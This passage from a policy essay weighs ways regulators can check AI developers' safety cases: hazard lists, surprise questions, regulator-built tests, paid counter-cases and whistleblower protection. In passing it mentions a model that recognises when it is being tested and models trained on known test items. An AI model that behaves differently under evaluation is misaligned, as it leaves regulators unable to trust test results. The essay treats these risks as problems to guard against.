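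The regulator has to draft the list and keep it current, which takes little work compared with testing models. Developers have to write about some hazards that do not apply to them. Keeping the list current is easier if the regulator can change it without new legislation. New York's law starts with seven questions, and the power to add others may eventually matter more than the original seven. According to MultiState, the state's Department of Financial Services may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", so it could add a question about a new hazard by regulation.

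Developers tend to focus on the hazards a list names, so the safety case should also include a section on how the developer searched for other hazards, who did the search by name, and how much time they had. A reviewer can check those facts, even though nobody can prove that a search found everything.

### Questions and tests the developer cannot prepare for

A regulator can ask some questions without notice after the developer has submitted its case. Suppose the regulator draws five questions at random from a pool of 200, and the developer has prepared answers to 60 of the 200. The chance that all five are among those 60 is about 0.2%, so the developer prepares best by understanding its own model well.

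Unannounced questions expose a negligent developer that cannot explain its own evidence. They also make deception harder, particularly if the regulator puts the same question to several employees separately, because the employees would have to agree on a false story in advance. The main drawback is that surprise questions can be unfair to a company, which is entitled to know what standard it has to meet. They should therefore be about the evidence behind the company's claims and not introduce new requirements. It would be reasonable to ask for the log of a test the company says it ran, but failure to run a test that nobody has ever required would be a poor reason to refuse a release.

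A stronger measure is for the regulator to choose the test. If the regulator builds the practice network, Larch's developer cannot pick one that is too hard to break into. This guards against both careless and self-serving test design. A deceptive developer could still submit a more cautious version of Larch than the one it sells, so the regulator should repeat part of the test through an ordinary customer account. None of these measures solves the problem of a model that recognises the test.

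It is also the most expensive of these designs. The regulator needs skilled staff, computing power and secure access to unreleased models, and it must update the tests as models improve. A badly designed official test could pass unsafe models from every developer.

Regulators would want to keep tests the same so they can compare models, but change them so developers can't train for them. They can do some of both by keeping half of the tasks and replacing the other half each time, then comparing a model's results on the two halves. A model that refuses 98% of the old requests but only 60% of equally difficult new ones has probably been trained on the old ones.

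### Paying for the case against

A regulator could also pay critics to write a counter-case to each safety case and require the developer to answer it. OpenAI's internal dissenting report has a similar purpose, but its author works for the company and so has more to fear from finding a serious fault than an outside critic does.

Counter-cases are best at exposing honest but weak reasoning, such as DeepMind's comparison between AI systems and employees. They are little help when a developer has concealed a fact, unless the critic can see internal records. The DeepMind review took four person-months, and at that rate ten counter-cases a year would need three or four full-time people. The delay may be a bigger problem, because a developer could release a new model before the critics have finished with the old one. A first reading by several experienced people would be quicker and would probably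 catch many of the serious faults.

Someone other than the developer should choose the critics. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, and the same charge could pay for the critics. Illinois could also pay its auditors this way, so that they would have less reason to worry about whether a company will hire them again.

The state could pay critics a bonus for each fault that a neutral panel upholds. The developer has already argued that the model is safe, so a critic with a reason to argue the opposite may be useful. It would be a bad way to pay an auditor, whose job is to reach a balanced view. The panel would have to reject trivial faults, or critics would submit dozens of them.

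### Protecting the people who know

Employees can reveal an omission that no inspector would know to look for. This makes whistleblower protection the main defence against a deceptive developer. It doesn't help if the company is so negligent that nobody there knows about the hazard.

Suppose 20 employees know that the developer left out Larch's fifth test. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance becomes 64%. Both figures are likely too high because employees do not decide independently, and a dismissal that frightens one will probably frighten the rest. The example still shows how a small change in each person's willingness to report can greatly increase the chance that someone does.

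The Illinois act forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them. These protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across the fifth test would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

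Protecting employees who report concerns costs the state little beyond investigating the reports, some of which will be mistaken. Companies risk losing trade secrets if an employee reveals too much. In October 2026, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they had left over safety concerns, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). They could speak publicly partly because they had already left. The law should also protect employees who speak while still in the job, when they can see current records and there may be time to stop a release.

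### When fixed content becomes routine

The most serious objection to all these combinations is that any fixed requirement eventually turns into box-ticking. A developer might write a good answer about cyberattacks for one model, have its lawyers approve the wording, and reuse it in the next five safety cases. The near-perfect checklist figures from the Ontario hospitals suggest how easily this happens. Even whistleblower protection can become a formality. The Illinois act lets a company inform its staff of their rights by sending them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it, which many will presumably do without reading it.

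Developers can prepare most easily for a standing list of hazards, because they see it in advance and answer it repeatedly. Unannounced questions and new test tasks are harder to prepare for, provided the regulator keeps replacing them. A counter-case responds to a particular argument, but critics who use the same template every year will also become predictable.

Regulators could give each compulsory question an expiry date and renew it only if the answers have been useful. They could check whether answers differ between models, whether an answer has ever led someone to delay a release, and whether developers have started copying last year's text.

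A regulator could still be wrong to drop a question that every developer answers the same way. For example, every developer may report a test for cyberattacks because the regulator asks about it, and some might stop testing if the regulator stopped asking. The regulator could first make the question optional for a few developers and see whether they keep running the test.
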